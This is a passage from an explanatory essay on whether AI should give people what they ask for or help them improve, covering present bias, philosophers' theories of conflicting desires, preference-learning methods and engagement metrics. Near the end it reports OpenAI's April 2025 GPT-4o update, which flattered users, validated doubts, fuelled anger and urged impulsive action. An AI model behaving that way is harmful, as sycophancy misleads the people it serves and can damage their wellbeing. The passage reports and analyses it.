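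Someone who is partly aware of her weakness can be worse off than someone who is unaware of it. If Ana's β is 0.5 but she believes it is 0.55, she expects next week's session to feel like −0.5, so she agrees to an on-the-spot fine of 0.6 for skipping it, which looks sufficient. On the night, the session feels like −1, so she skips it and pays the fine. *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment with people on low incomes, found a similar pattern. Customers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of customers defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low.

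### Limits on a phone

The best evidence that many people do want such help comes from a study of smartphone use. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through ads on Facebook and Instagram. They let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on apps such as Instagram and YouTube. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not simply override it. Although limits were optional, 78 per cent of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the last weeks of the experiment. Use of the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people gave up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature.

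Allcott and colleagues argue that confusion might explain the gym contracts but cannot explain this, because their participants lived with the limits for three months and could have dropped them. The people who used the limits also tended to report more trouble with their phones. Scrolling today makes a person want to scroll more tomorrow, and after allowing for this habit, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the time people spend on these apps. People who were paid to cut down for three weeks were still using the apps for 12 minutes less a day six weeks after the payments ended. Habit could also help to explain why the chess players asked for more help each week.

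The participants were not typical, since they had answered an advertisement and were willing to install software that tracked their phones. The surveys also helped them set limits that matched the use they considered ideal. In a later summary, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song write that merely offering the feature would probably have had less effect.

A phone limit is also easier to live with than a contract to study. It carries no fine, a person can change it for the next day, and keeping to it takes no effort because the phone enforces it. People seem more willing to block a temptation than to commit themselves to a chore. Blocking Instagram frees 22 minutes of Ana's evening, but she still has to make herself study statistics.

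### Other explanations

Dislike of mental effort, rather than present bias, could explain why people put off improvements. Perhaps Ana finds statistics so unpleasant that an evening of it brings her 12 units of displeasure for a benefit of 10. That would explain why she asks for the answer, but she would then also refuse a session next week. In the Berkeley experiment, the tasks were equally dull in both weeks, so dullness cannot explain why students moved them. The students might have moved them because the work was worse than they had expected, but they did some of each task before every decision, partly to prevent such surprises.

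Dislike of effort could explain more of people's behaviour than present bias does. The Berkeley students postponed only two minutes of work, whereas a serious course takes hours of effort, which count against it even when it is far in the future. Present bias also adds to the dislike of effort, since a person with a β of 0.75 treats 6 units of immediate effort as though they were 8.

Doubt about the benefit can look like present bias on any one evening. If Ana thinks she has only an even chance of ever using statistics, she counts the benefit of 10 as 5 and turns down tonight's session by the same margin of 1. But she has the same doubt when she thinks about next week, so she doesn't plan to study then either. Uncertainty about the evening itself is harder to rule out as the reason for a broken plan, because she may plan for an average Thursday and then have a bad one. Augenblick and colleagues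 simulated this uncertainty and found that it would generally have made their students look less present-biased than they were. However, their students knew they would be paid, while someone who studies statistics has no guarantee of benefiting from it.

One possible explanation is that people do not mean what they say. Ana may say she wants to learn statistics because it sounds better than admitting she just wants to pass. Some members accepted contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less, which suggests that people often agree to whatever a researcher offers, and they may be just as agreeable when describing their goals. But the gym members had paid hundreds of dollars, and the phone users gave up money to have their use limited. The limits also reduced use more among people who had said beforehand that they wanted to cut down, which we would not expect if those statements were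 insincere.

All of these people had already joined a gym or agreed to have their phones monitored, so they were probably more sincere than someone who says in a survey that she would like to learn more. But the studies covered exercise, phone use and copying Greek letters, and none of them examined the decision to learn.

Researchers could test Ana's case with an experiment. On Monday, they would ask a class whether an AI should teach them or give them the answers when they do Thursday's homework. Before the students chose, the researchers would tell a random half that their choice was binding. On Thursday, they would ask everyone again and give the other half what they choose then. Students who simply dislike the work, or doubt its value, should choose answers on both days. Those with present bias should choose lessons on Monday and answers on Thursday. Students who only like to sound studious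 should also choose lessons on Monday, but far less often if they know the choice is binding.

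## Which of a person's conflicting wants has the better claim to be fulfilled?

A student might ask an AI for lessons on Monday, then ask for the answers instead on Thursday. The AI can fulfil only one of these requests. Present bias may explain why she changed her mind, but that doesn't show that Thursday's request matters less. Philosophers have proposed several reasons for favouring one request over the other, while some economists deny that either shows her true preference.

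### People who have tried both

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things worth having for their own sake. Critics called this a philosophy fit for pigs. Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that some kinds of pleasure are better than others. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if all or almost all people who know both prefer it, even when it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other. He expected these people to choose the pleasures of thought, feeling and imagination over those of the body.

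Gibbs (1986) points out in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* that, on Mill's account, only experienced and competent judges can measure the quality or quantity of a pleasure. Nobody can check their verdict against anything else, so the measurement depends heavily on who counts as a judge.

Plenty of educated people spend their evenings watching television. Mill had two explanations for such choices. Some people give in to the nearer pleasure while knowing it is worth less, which an economist might now call present bias. Others have lost the ability to enjoy higher pleasures because their work and company left them no time to exercise it. He doubted that anyone who could still enjoy both kinds equally had ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower".

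A researcher could use these explanations to explain away any result. Suppose she asks 100 people who enjoyed mathematics at university whether they would rather give up mathematics or television for good. Fifty-five keep mathematics and 45 keep television. If she disqualifies the 45 because they must have lost their taste for mathematics, the remaining judges all prefer mathematics, as they would have whatever the split.

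She could instead test people's taste before asking what they prefer, by giving all 100 a good puzzle and noting who becomes absorbed in it. If 80 become absorbed, and 48 of those would keep mathematics, then 60 per cent of the competent judges prefer it. That is well short of "almost all", so Mill would be wrong about mathematics. His claim can therefore be false, provided that someone identifies the judges without looking at their answers, which Mill did not say how to do.

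Mill's comparison is also about giving something up for good, so Ana's request for answers on one evening is no evidence against him. A woman may watch television most evenings and still refuse to give up mathematics for any number of programmes. But people tend to overstate the value of what they have, or else understate the value of what they don't. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes an experiment in which students who owned a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Educated people may overvalue their education in the same way. The experiment doesn't show which price is right, so their attachment could come from knowing what education is worth or just from having it.

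Even if Mill's judges were right, their verdict would be about people in general. If 95 out of 100 prefer mathematics, Ana may be one of the other five. The judges' experience gives her a good reason to try a few lessons, but much less reason to continue if she has tried them properly and still finds them dreary.

### Wanting to want

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked for the answer in the person's own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he compares three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he also wants the desire to abstain to be the one that determines what he does. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and thinks it entitles the addict to say that the craving makes him take the drug against his will. The second addict,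 whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire wins. The third is delighted to be addicted and would restore the craving if it faded.

Frankfurt distinguishes merely wishing to have a desire from wanting that desire to be the one you act on, which he calls a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so that he can understand his patients, without wanting to take it. Many people may wish for self-improvement in this weaker way. Ana might like to be someone who finds statistics thrilling, yet not want to spend her evenings on it. A lesson would then not give her what she wants, though it would if she were like the man in another of Frankfurt's examples, who wants to act on his desire to concentrate on his work.

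Frankfurt was explaining what it is to have a free will. He did not claim that other people or machines should fulfil second-order volitions. CEV makes that further claim when it appeals to "the people we wished we were".

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why the higher desire should have any special authority. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it only adds another contender to the conflict. The addict might not care whether his second-order volition wins, and if a third-order desire has to settle that, the same doubt arises about the third. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and answered that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to one desire, after which no further question arises. Watson thought this answer was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment mattered rather than the ranking of desires.

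According to the philosopher Scanlon, Frankfurt put more weight in his later articles on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire. That improves the theory, since a half-hearted wish to be studious is a poor guide to which want should be fulfilled. But it gives no answer for people who don't identify wholeheartedly with either of their conflicting desires. Ana may be one of them, since she is sorry to miss the lesson and relieved to have the answers.

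Watson proposes that people have values as well as desires. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are the aims and principles that she would defend as part of a good life if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Those values have a special claim because she can't step back from all of them at once. She can reject one only by relying on others that she keeps.

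The theory does not automatically favour effort over ease. Watson observes that upbringing can leave people with desires that have as little to do with their values as any craving. Someone may feel unable to divorce or to move away from her family even though she sees no good reason not to. If Ana feels guilty about not studying only because her parents taught her to, her guilt has no more authority than her laziness. She may also value rest rather than merely crave it. A lecturer at Pomona College asks students to think of someone who wishes she lacked a desire but would be freer if she acted on it. A woman who is ashamed of wanting to paint because her family thinks it frivolous fits this description.

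It can be hard to tell what someone values, as Watson admits. A strong desire may colour a person's judgement while it lasts, so that on Thursday night Ana sincerely thinks the exercises are pointless. Watson would look at what she thinks before and after the desire. This is sensible if her calm judgements agree with each other, but people's calm judgements can depend on where they are and what they have been thinking about.

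### A better-informed self

CEV gives authority to what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Similar theories are much older, and many of them rely on reflective endorsement, the approval a person would give to a choice or habit after informed and unhurried thought.

Peter Railton set out an influential version in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A Lonnie who knew all the facts would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's theory that makes clear fluids good for him.

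Railton asks what the informed self would want *for the actual self*. This wording matters because an Ana who knew everything would already know statistics and wouldn't need a lesson herself. She could still want the real Ana to take one. Or she could want the real Ana to copy the answers and go to bed, knowing how tired the real Ana is and how little she will use statistics.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that one mind could hold all the information these accounts need. To compare two lives fairly, the informed self must know what each is like from the inside. But part of what it is like to live in a small religious community may be never having known anything else, and a person who has also lived as a city lawyer can't experience that. If she lives the two lives in turn, the first will affect how she experiences the second. If she forgets each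 life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end, we have no obvious reason to trust her reaction to the shock of remembering.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raised a related problem about personality. A timid person and a bold one can learn the same facts about mountaineering and respond quite differently. If the informed Ana keeps her present character, some lives will not appeal to her however much she knows about them. If her character changes until she can appreciate every life, the actual Ana may reasonably ask why she should take advice from someone so different from her.

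Both objections are most damaging when the choice is between whole lives. To advise Ana on whether to spend an hour practising or copying, her informed self needs to know what she will remember next week, how the exam will go and how she will feel about it, but does not need to have lived as a lawyer. Railton's theory may therefore work well enough for homework but badly for choosing what sort of mind to have, which is the kind of decision Yudkowsky's imagined future would offer everyone.

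The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who bases value on people's wants should correct those wants at all. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his reply to Sobel, notes that theories of this kind rarely let all of our actual responses count. We trust someone with a good clock about the time because there is a correct time for her to find out. If nothing is good for Ana apart from what she wants, there is no such independent fact for her better-informed self to find. One answer is that people want things because of what those things are really like. Yudkowsky's Fred wanted a diamond, so telling him which box it is in serves a want he already has. But if Ana knows exactly what each choice involves and is still torn, there is no mistake for more information to correct.

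Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) explores how badly things could go when a person's informed self differs greatly from the actual one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light between mirrors, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. The present Carlsmith would prefer a field of happy puppies. He would agree with the giant brain after going through the process that produced it, but that proves little, since brainwashing also makes people agree with the brainwasher. A less exotic example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns every altruist who reads it into an egoist, even though those readers might say afterwards that it helped them see more clearly.

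Someone therefore has to decide which ways of becoming better informed to trust. That decision could be based on Ana's present wishes, but these may conflict or be mistaken. Basing it on her improved wishes would be circular, because we would first need to know how to improve them. Carlsmith allows that his many possible improved selves might still agree about some things. Hardly any, for example, would want him to eat bricks. He ends by treating them as advisers he may consult, but he still chooses which to heed, and so what sort of person to be.

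If nearly every better-informed version of Ana would tell her not to copy her way through a course she must pass, regardless of which facts that version learned first, the advice deserves weight. These versions are much less likely to agree on whether she should become a statistician.

### When the choice changes the chooser

Self-improvement is harder to judge than a choice between milk and water, because it changes the person whose wants are used to judge it. In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. A woman can't decide by imagining what motherhood would be like for her, because she hasn't experienced it and her preferences may change once she has.

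Asking whether Ana would be glad afterwards doesn't help. She might be delighted that she persisted with a year of statistics lessons, but she might be just as delighted if she took the answers and spent the time learning the guitar. Either choice would shape the Ana who later approves of it, and her approval wouldn't show that the other choice would have been a mistake.

Critics reply that people can rely on evidence from others who have made the same choice. Paul accepts that such evidence exists, but thinks that someone who decides by it alone has set aside her own view of how she wants to live. Paul suggests choosing partly on the basis of whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. The critics have the stronger argument in the case of learning statistics, because Ana can sit in on a lesson, talk to last year's students and stop whenever she likes. Paul's argument is stronger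 when applied to a brain implant, or a drug that makes a shy man outgoing, where the change comes quickly and may be hard to reverse.

Dementia raises the same difficulty in reverse. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, starts from the common idea that people choosing for someone else should be guided partly by that person's values, and considers patients who no longer care about things that once mattered to them. A retired violinist may now ignore Bach and enjoy only advertising jingles. Many people feel that her old values still matter. They are less inclined to give weight to values that someone has never held, such as the love of statistics that Ana might acquire. But if only present values counted, no one would ever have a reason to acquire a taste.

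In *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard (2018) tries to explain how people can have such a reason. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student can't yet hear what is valuable in it, so that value can't be her whole reason for listening. She also wants more than a good mark, because she would feel she had failed if she passed the class and still found symphonies dull. Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that partly depends on a value she grasps only dimly and expects to understand better as she learns. Until then, she may need lesser motives to keep going, such as a reward for sitting through a whole concert.

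This makes Paul's cases somewhat less mysterious, because people usually acquire new values over months or years of effort rather than all at once. It also explains why aspiring learners' requests look half-hearted. Someone who does not yet enjoy statistics will ask for lessons less eagerly than an enthusiast, even if she very much wants to become one.

Anybody could claim to be aspiring. Callard's account supplies a partial test, since aspiration is something a person does and not just a feeling about the future. An aspiring music lover listens, gets bored, notices what she missed and listens again. If Ana copies every answer for a whole term, she is not aspiring to learn statistics, whatever she says. However, the account doesn't separate good aspirations from bad ones, since a teenager can work just as hard at becoming a ruthless gangster.

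### No true self underneath

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the method of working out what people would choose if they made no errors. The method assumes that people have consistent preferences beneath their inconsistent choices, and the economists argue that no psychological theory gives us reason to believe this.

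They test the idea on Joe, who picks whichever dessert a cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings along with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cream cake. But no formula converts health into enjoyment, so his reasoning may leave the choice open. If so, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of logic. He could adopt a fixed preference, but he would be inventing it, so it wouldn't be evidence of what Joe had wanted all along.

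Plans made in advance have the same problem. The same paper describes a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Present bias can't explain this, because everyone was choosing a snack for the following week. Ana's plan to study may likewise depend on whether she makes it after an inspiring lecture or a bad day.

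Hausman, who defends a cautious form of the method, replied that we can sometimes see which choice reflects what matters most to someone. If Joe generally cares about his health and looks, and bitterly regrets his sugar binges, the fruit serves him better. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) responded in *‘On the Econ within’* by describing a Joe who also cares about small pleasures and thinks that people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which of these is his true self won't help, because he may answer differently in the two places.

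Ana's two moods fit this description. At breakfast she thinks about the exam and wishes she had studied, while at eleven at night she thinks about sleep and would be annoyed with an AI that insisted on a lesson. Both concerns are hers, and when we call the breakfast view "reflective", we may only mean that we share it.

Infante and his co-authors accept that people make mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing, when everybody agrees that paying less is better. They also grant that a model with two conflicting selves may suit a drug user who keeps trying to quit and failing. The phone users who kept limits on their own apps for months look more like the drug user than like Joe. If Ana asks for lessons week after week, and is cross with herself each time she gives up, her choices show more of a pattern than Joe's.

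*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the method without assuming an inner rational agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. We would then ask which preferences would make Ana's attitudes consistent, but there may be several answers. She could become consistent by studying, or by dropping the ambition to study. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that the main approaches use different principles to infer what people really prefer. Some insist on preferences that stay the same in every context, and others on consumer sovereignty.

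Sugden instead proposes respecting people's choices, and their opportunity to make them, without looking for preferences behind them. This comes closest to what a request-fulfilling AI does, which is to give Ana what she asks for at eleven at night without judging who she really is. But a person can also choose to limit her later choices. If Ana tells the AI on Monday to refuse her request on Thursday, respect for choice supports both Monday's instruction and Thursday's request, so we need some other basis for deciding between them.

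### Good whether or not she wants it

All these theories make what is good for people depend in some way on what they want or enjoy. Perfectionists hold instead that developing human capacities, such as knowledge, reasoning and skill, makes a life better even for someone who doesn't care about them. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought that a good human life consists in doing distinctively human activities well. Thomas Hurka defended a modern version in *Perfectionism* (1993).

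A case in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) makes the view attractive. An intelligent man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass in neatly shaped lawns. He isn't confused or unhappy, and we may suppose that full information would not change his mind. Rawls accepted that counting grass is good for this man. Many readers feel that he is wasting his life, and a theory based on wants can't easily explain why.

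Railton gave the standard reply in *Facts and Values*, arguing that anything good for a person must be able to appeal to her, at least if she were rational and aware of the facts. A good that could never appeal to her seems to belong to somebody else's idea of her life. Hurka partly avoids this objection by distinguishing a person's perfection from her well-being, so he can say that the grass counter is happy but his life still lacks something valuable. This distinction makes Hurka's view more defensible, but it is then less clear why an AI meant to serve the grass counter should care about his perfection.

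Perfectionists must also say which capacities matter. People are able to deceive, gossip and hold grudges, and developing these abilities doesn't seem to improve a life. They are part of human nature too, so excluding them takes a further judgement about which parts of that nature are worth developing. Even if reasoning is worth developing, it doesn't follow that Ana should study statistics, since she could develop her mind by learning Arabic while an AI did her homework.

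A designer who adopted perfectionism would give up volition-based alignment, because the designer's list would determine what is good. But perfectionists need not support forcing improvement on people. They could hold that learning is good for Ana and that choosing for herself is good too, perhaps because choosing is one of the capacities that matter.

### Three versions of Ana

The positions' verdicts depend on why Ana asks for the answers. In the table, one Ana keeps starting to study and giving up, and is frustrated with herself each time. Another talks about learning only because her parents admire it. The last has studied enough statistics to enjoy it, but prefers television and is content with that. "Either" means the theory does not settle the matter without more facts.

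| Whose view | Keeps trying and giving up | Wants to please her parents | Calmly prefers television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Lesson, if experienced judges prefer learning | Lesson, on the same condition | Lesson, unless many judges agree with her |
| Frankfurt | Lesson | Lesson, if she wants that wish to move her | Answers |
| Watson | Lesson, if she thinks it worthwhile | Answers | Answers |
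| Railton | Probably a lesson | Either | Answers, if more facts would not change her mind |
| Callard | Lesson | Answers | Answers |
| Infante and colleagues | Either | Answers | Answers |
| Perfectionists | Lesson, or some other serious pursuit | The same | The same |

The table omits Paul because her argument concerns how people should choose when they can't foresee what they will value, and people deciding whether to take a term of statistics usually can. Frankfurt and Watson differ about the version of Ana who wants to please her parents because Frankfurt allows people to form second-order volitions for any reason, or even capriciously. That is a weakness if the theory is to guide an AI, because the AI could end up serving her parents' ambitions.

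The wish to learn has its strongest claim when a person believes, across many different moods, that learning is worthwhile and keeps trying to act on that belief, even if she often fails. Nearly every position then favours teaching her, and critics of the idea of true preferences have their weakest objections. When a person knows what she is missing and is content without it, only Mill and the perfectionists still favour learning, and both must rely on other people's judgement over her own. In that case her refusal has the better claim, at least for an AI whose purpose is to give people what they want.

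An AI would first have to know which Ana it was dealing with. All three might type exactly the same request.

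## Can an AI learn that people want to improve if their choices do not show it?

An AI could try to tell which Ana it is dealing with from what she does, how she rates the help she gets, and what she says, but each of these can fail to show that she wants to improve.

### Behaviour, ratings and words

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a score for good and bad outcomes, and the machine learns to act in ways that increase it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes a person's actions and searches for the reward that would make those actions sensible. This is an algorithmic version of Samuelson's revealed preference. For example, if a driver always brakes for pedestrians, the machine can infer that she cares more about not hitting anyone than about saving a few seconds.

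The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues built on this idea with assistance games. In these games, a person and a machine both succeed only if the person gets what she wants, but only she knows what that is. Because the machine starts out uncertain, it has a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept corrections. Such a machine would treat Ana's request for answers as inconclusive evidence of what she wants. How much it learned would still depend on its assumptions about how her requests relate to her wants.

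Companies that make chatbots rely heavily on people's ratings to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers and say which is better. A second AI, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written principles, but human feedback remains central.

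People can also say what they want, in a survey or in an instruction to the chatbot. This can reveal wishes that never show in their behaviour, although many people who say they will save more next month do not.

### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose an evening of study takes 6 units of effort. Leo has no present bias and values the skill at 5, so studying tonight is worth −6 + 5 = −1 to him. Ana, from the earlier example of present bias, values the skill at 10 but has a β of 0.5, so studying tonight is also worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 to her, and both refuse.

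Watching more evenings like this one does not help an AI choose between the two explanations, because each refusal fits both equally well. If the AI starts by giving them equal odds, the odds are still equal after a hundred evenings. An AI that assumed nobody has present bias would do worse, because it would be certain that Ana values the skill at less than 6.

Many systems allow for human error but treat it as random. Suppose the AI assumes that a student who wants to study skips studying by accident one evening in five. The chance of five accidents in a row is about 1 in 3,000, so after five refusals the AI would be nearly sure that Ana does not want to study. But Ana refuses every time because of present bias, which is not random.

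The AI can learn more by asking a week ahead. The lesson is still worth −1 to Leo, so he refuses, but it is now worth +2 to Ana, so she accepts. The AI can also measure Ana's bias by varying the length of the lesson. Tonight, both will accept any lesson that takes less than 5 units of effort. A week ahead, Leo's limit is still 5, but Ana's is 10. That higher limit shows how much she values the skill, and dividing her limit tonight by her limit a week ahead gives her β of 0.5.

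### Inferring the weakness along with the want

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a system that estimates preferences and biases together. They represented a person's decision-making as a short computer program, with settings for what she likes, what she believes, how steeply she discounts the future and how random her choices are. The system then looks for settings that would make her choices likely.

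In their examples, people walk through a small town to find a meal. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. She may have acted at random, or she may have preferred the café until the doughnuts were close. If she was tempted, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it. But she must not like it so much more that she could walk past the doughnut shop.

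Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, which suggests that she wants to reach the café and expects to give in if she passes the doughnuts. The system can also consider that she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. A detour like Beth's would be useful evidence about Ana, because a student who switches off her internet connection before starting her exercises probably wants to do them and doesn't trust herself with the answers so close.

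In another example, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A system that ignores present bias infers that she prefers doughnuts, but Evans and colleagues' system gave a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café. That is not much above 50 per cent, but it is based on only three meals.

The researchers also asked 120 people to explain Alice's and Beth's walks, and explanations about temptation got the highest ratings. The participants had seen earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, so the result shows that people readily attribute a lapse to temptation when they already have a good idea of what someone wants.

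Evans and colleagues' system could detect temptation because they had programmed it to look for temptation. People have many other weaknesses, and some may be quite unlike the ones researchers have in mind. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) therefore explores whether a system could learn what people's biases are. In one of its examples, an overconfident walker takes the shortest path past a hazard because she underestimates the risk of slipping. Similarly, a student might copy her homework because she is too sure that she could do the work herself in the exam.

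### The same choices, different wants

Asking a week ahead distinguishes Ana from Leo, but not from Mia. Mia values the skill at only 5, but when she plans ahead she expects studying to take half the effort it really does.

| | Value of the skill | Tonight's session | Next week's session, asked today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, no bias | 5 | −6 + 5 = −1 | −6 + 5 = −1 |
| Ana, present bias | 10 | −6 + 5 = −1 | 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = +2 |
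| Mia, underrates future effort | 5 | −6 + 5 = −1 | −3 + 5 = +2 |

Varying the length of the lesson doesn't distinguish Ana from Mia, because both would accept any lesson under 5 units of effort tonight and any under 10 next week. But they need different help, since a lesson would leave Ana 10 − 6 = 4 units better off and Mia 1 unit worse off. Ana is therefore mistaken to refuse tonight, and Mia was mistaken to agree last week.

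Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a far more general result. They describe a person as a reward, which is what she wants, plus a "planner", which is all the reasoning, habit and bias that turns her wants into actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because the planner may be one that produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. They assume the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would not help.

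Scientists who face several explanations for the same facts usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe an explanation. By that measure, the simplest accounts of Ana's copying include these:

- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and always gets it.
- She wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever she wanted.
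- She wants the opposite of what she does, and gets it wrong every time.

These are absurd, but each is only slightly longer than a description of her behaviour. The rule can't even be used to distinguish a sensible account from its reverse. Suppose Ana loves learning and pursues it imperfectly. An account in which she hates learning and is just as imperfect at avoiding it fits the same behaviour and is about equally simple.

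The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true account of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to contain many detailed facts about her biases.

Despite this result, an AI could still learn what people want if it combined their behaviour with assumptions about how wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. One such assumption is that a choice Ana makes a week ahead is a better guide to what she wants than one she makes tonight. Another is that Mia is telling the truth when she says the lesson was much harder than she expected, which would let the AI distinguish her from Ana.

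A designer who chooses the assumption is therefore deciding which of a person's conflicting wants should count. The designer can't avoid this by asking people to judge their own rationality, because their answers are unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions changes how people assess their own values.

### When a well-meaning host refills the bowl

Many online platforms assume that what people do shows what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these platforms to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling it would probably have been kind if it had held salad.

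In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. When an item, such as a video, appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise the considered self chooses whether to stay. The platform wants users to be happy but can see only how long they stay.

Four quantities determine the outcome. The average value of an item to the considered self is v, and W is what she could gain by spending that time elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that her considered self still wants more, and a probability p that the impulsive self is hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". For a user who visits the platform, the expected results are:

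Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit she wanted, and the second covers the time after she has had enough. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.75, so she wants four items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
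| 0.889 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily more moreish, a user's visits would grow from four items to twelve while her benefit shrank to nothing. If the content became any more moreish, she would quit, because her considered self decides whether to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, visits are always longest at the point where the user gains nothing.

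The platform can't detect this from how long visits last. If it improved its content so that q rose to 0.8 with no moreishness, the user would view five items and gain 10. If it raised p to 0.5 instead, she would also view five items but gain only 7.

Visit length can also mislead when nothing is moreish, because people may stay longer just because it takes them longer to get what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. So an AI tutor would not necessarily teach better if its designer rewarded it for long conversations. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that longer visits are a good sign when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

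Copied homework does not fit the model neatly, because Ana gets her answer and leaves. A designer who measured time spent might even favour the lesson. But measuring how often she came back could lead the designer to make the host's mistake, because people can return more and more often for help that teaches them less, as the chess players did.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they meant to stay. In the table's worst case, the user would say that she wanted to view four items but viewed twelve. Kleinberg and colleagues assume without argument that the considered self is the real one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Infante and colleagues would reject this particular assumption for someone like Joe, who cares about small pleasures as well as his health.

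### An update that users liked

A rating seems better than a count of visits because people have to judge the answer, but they usually do so straight after reading it, before they have sat the exam or sent the letter. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and well-being, argues that ratings of single sessions favour answers that agree with people and make them feel supported, even when some discomfort or disagreement would help them more.

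In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

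Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to follow the users' response and finished releasing the update on a Friday. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to reduce the harm and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

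OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback also helped the company see the problem over that weekend. Even so, OpenAI had asked people whether they liked the model, got an accurate answer, and released a model it withdrew within days.

### Why people like being told they are right

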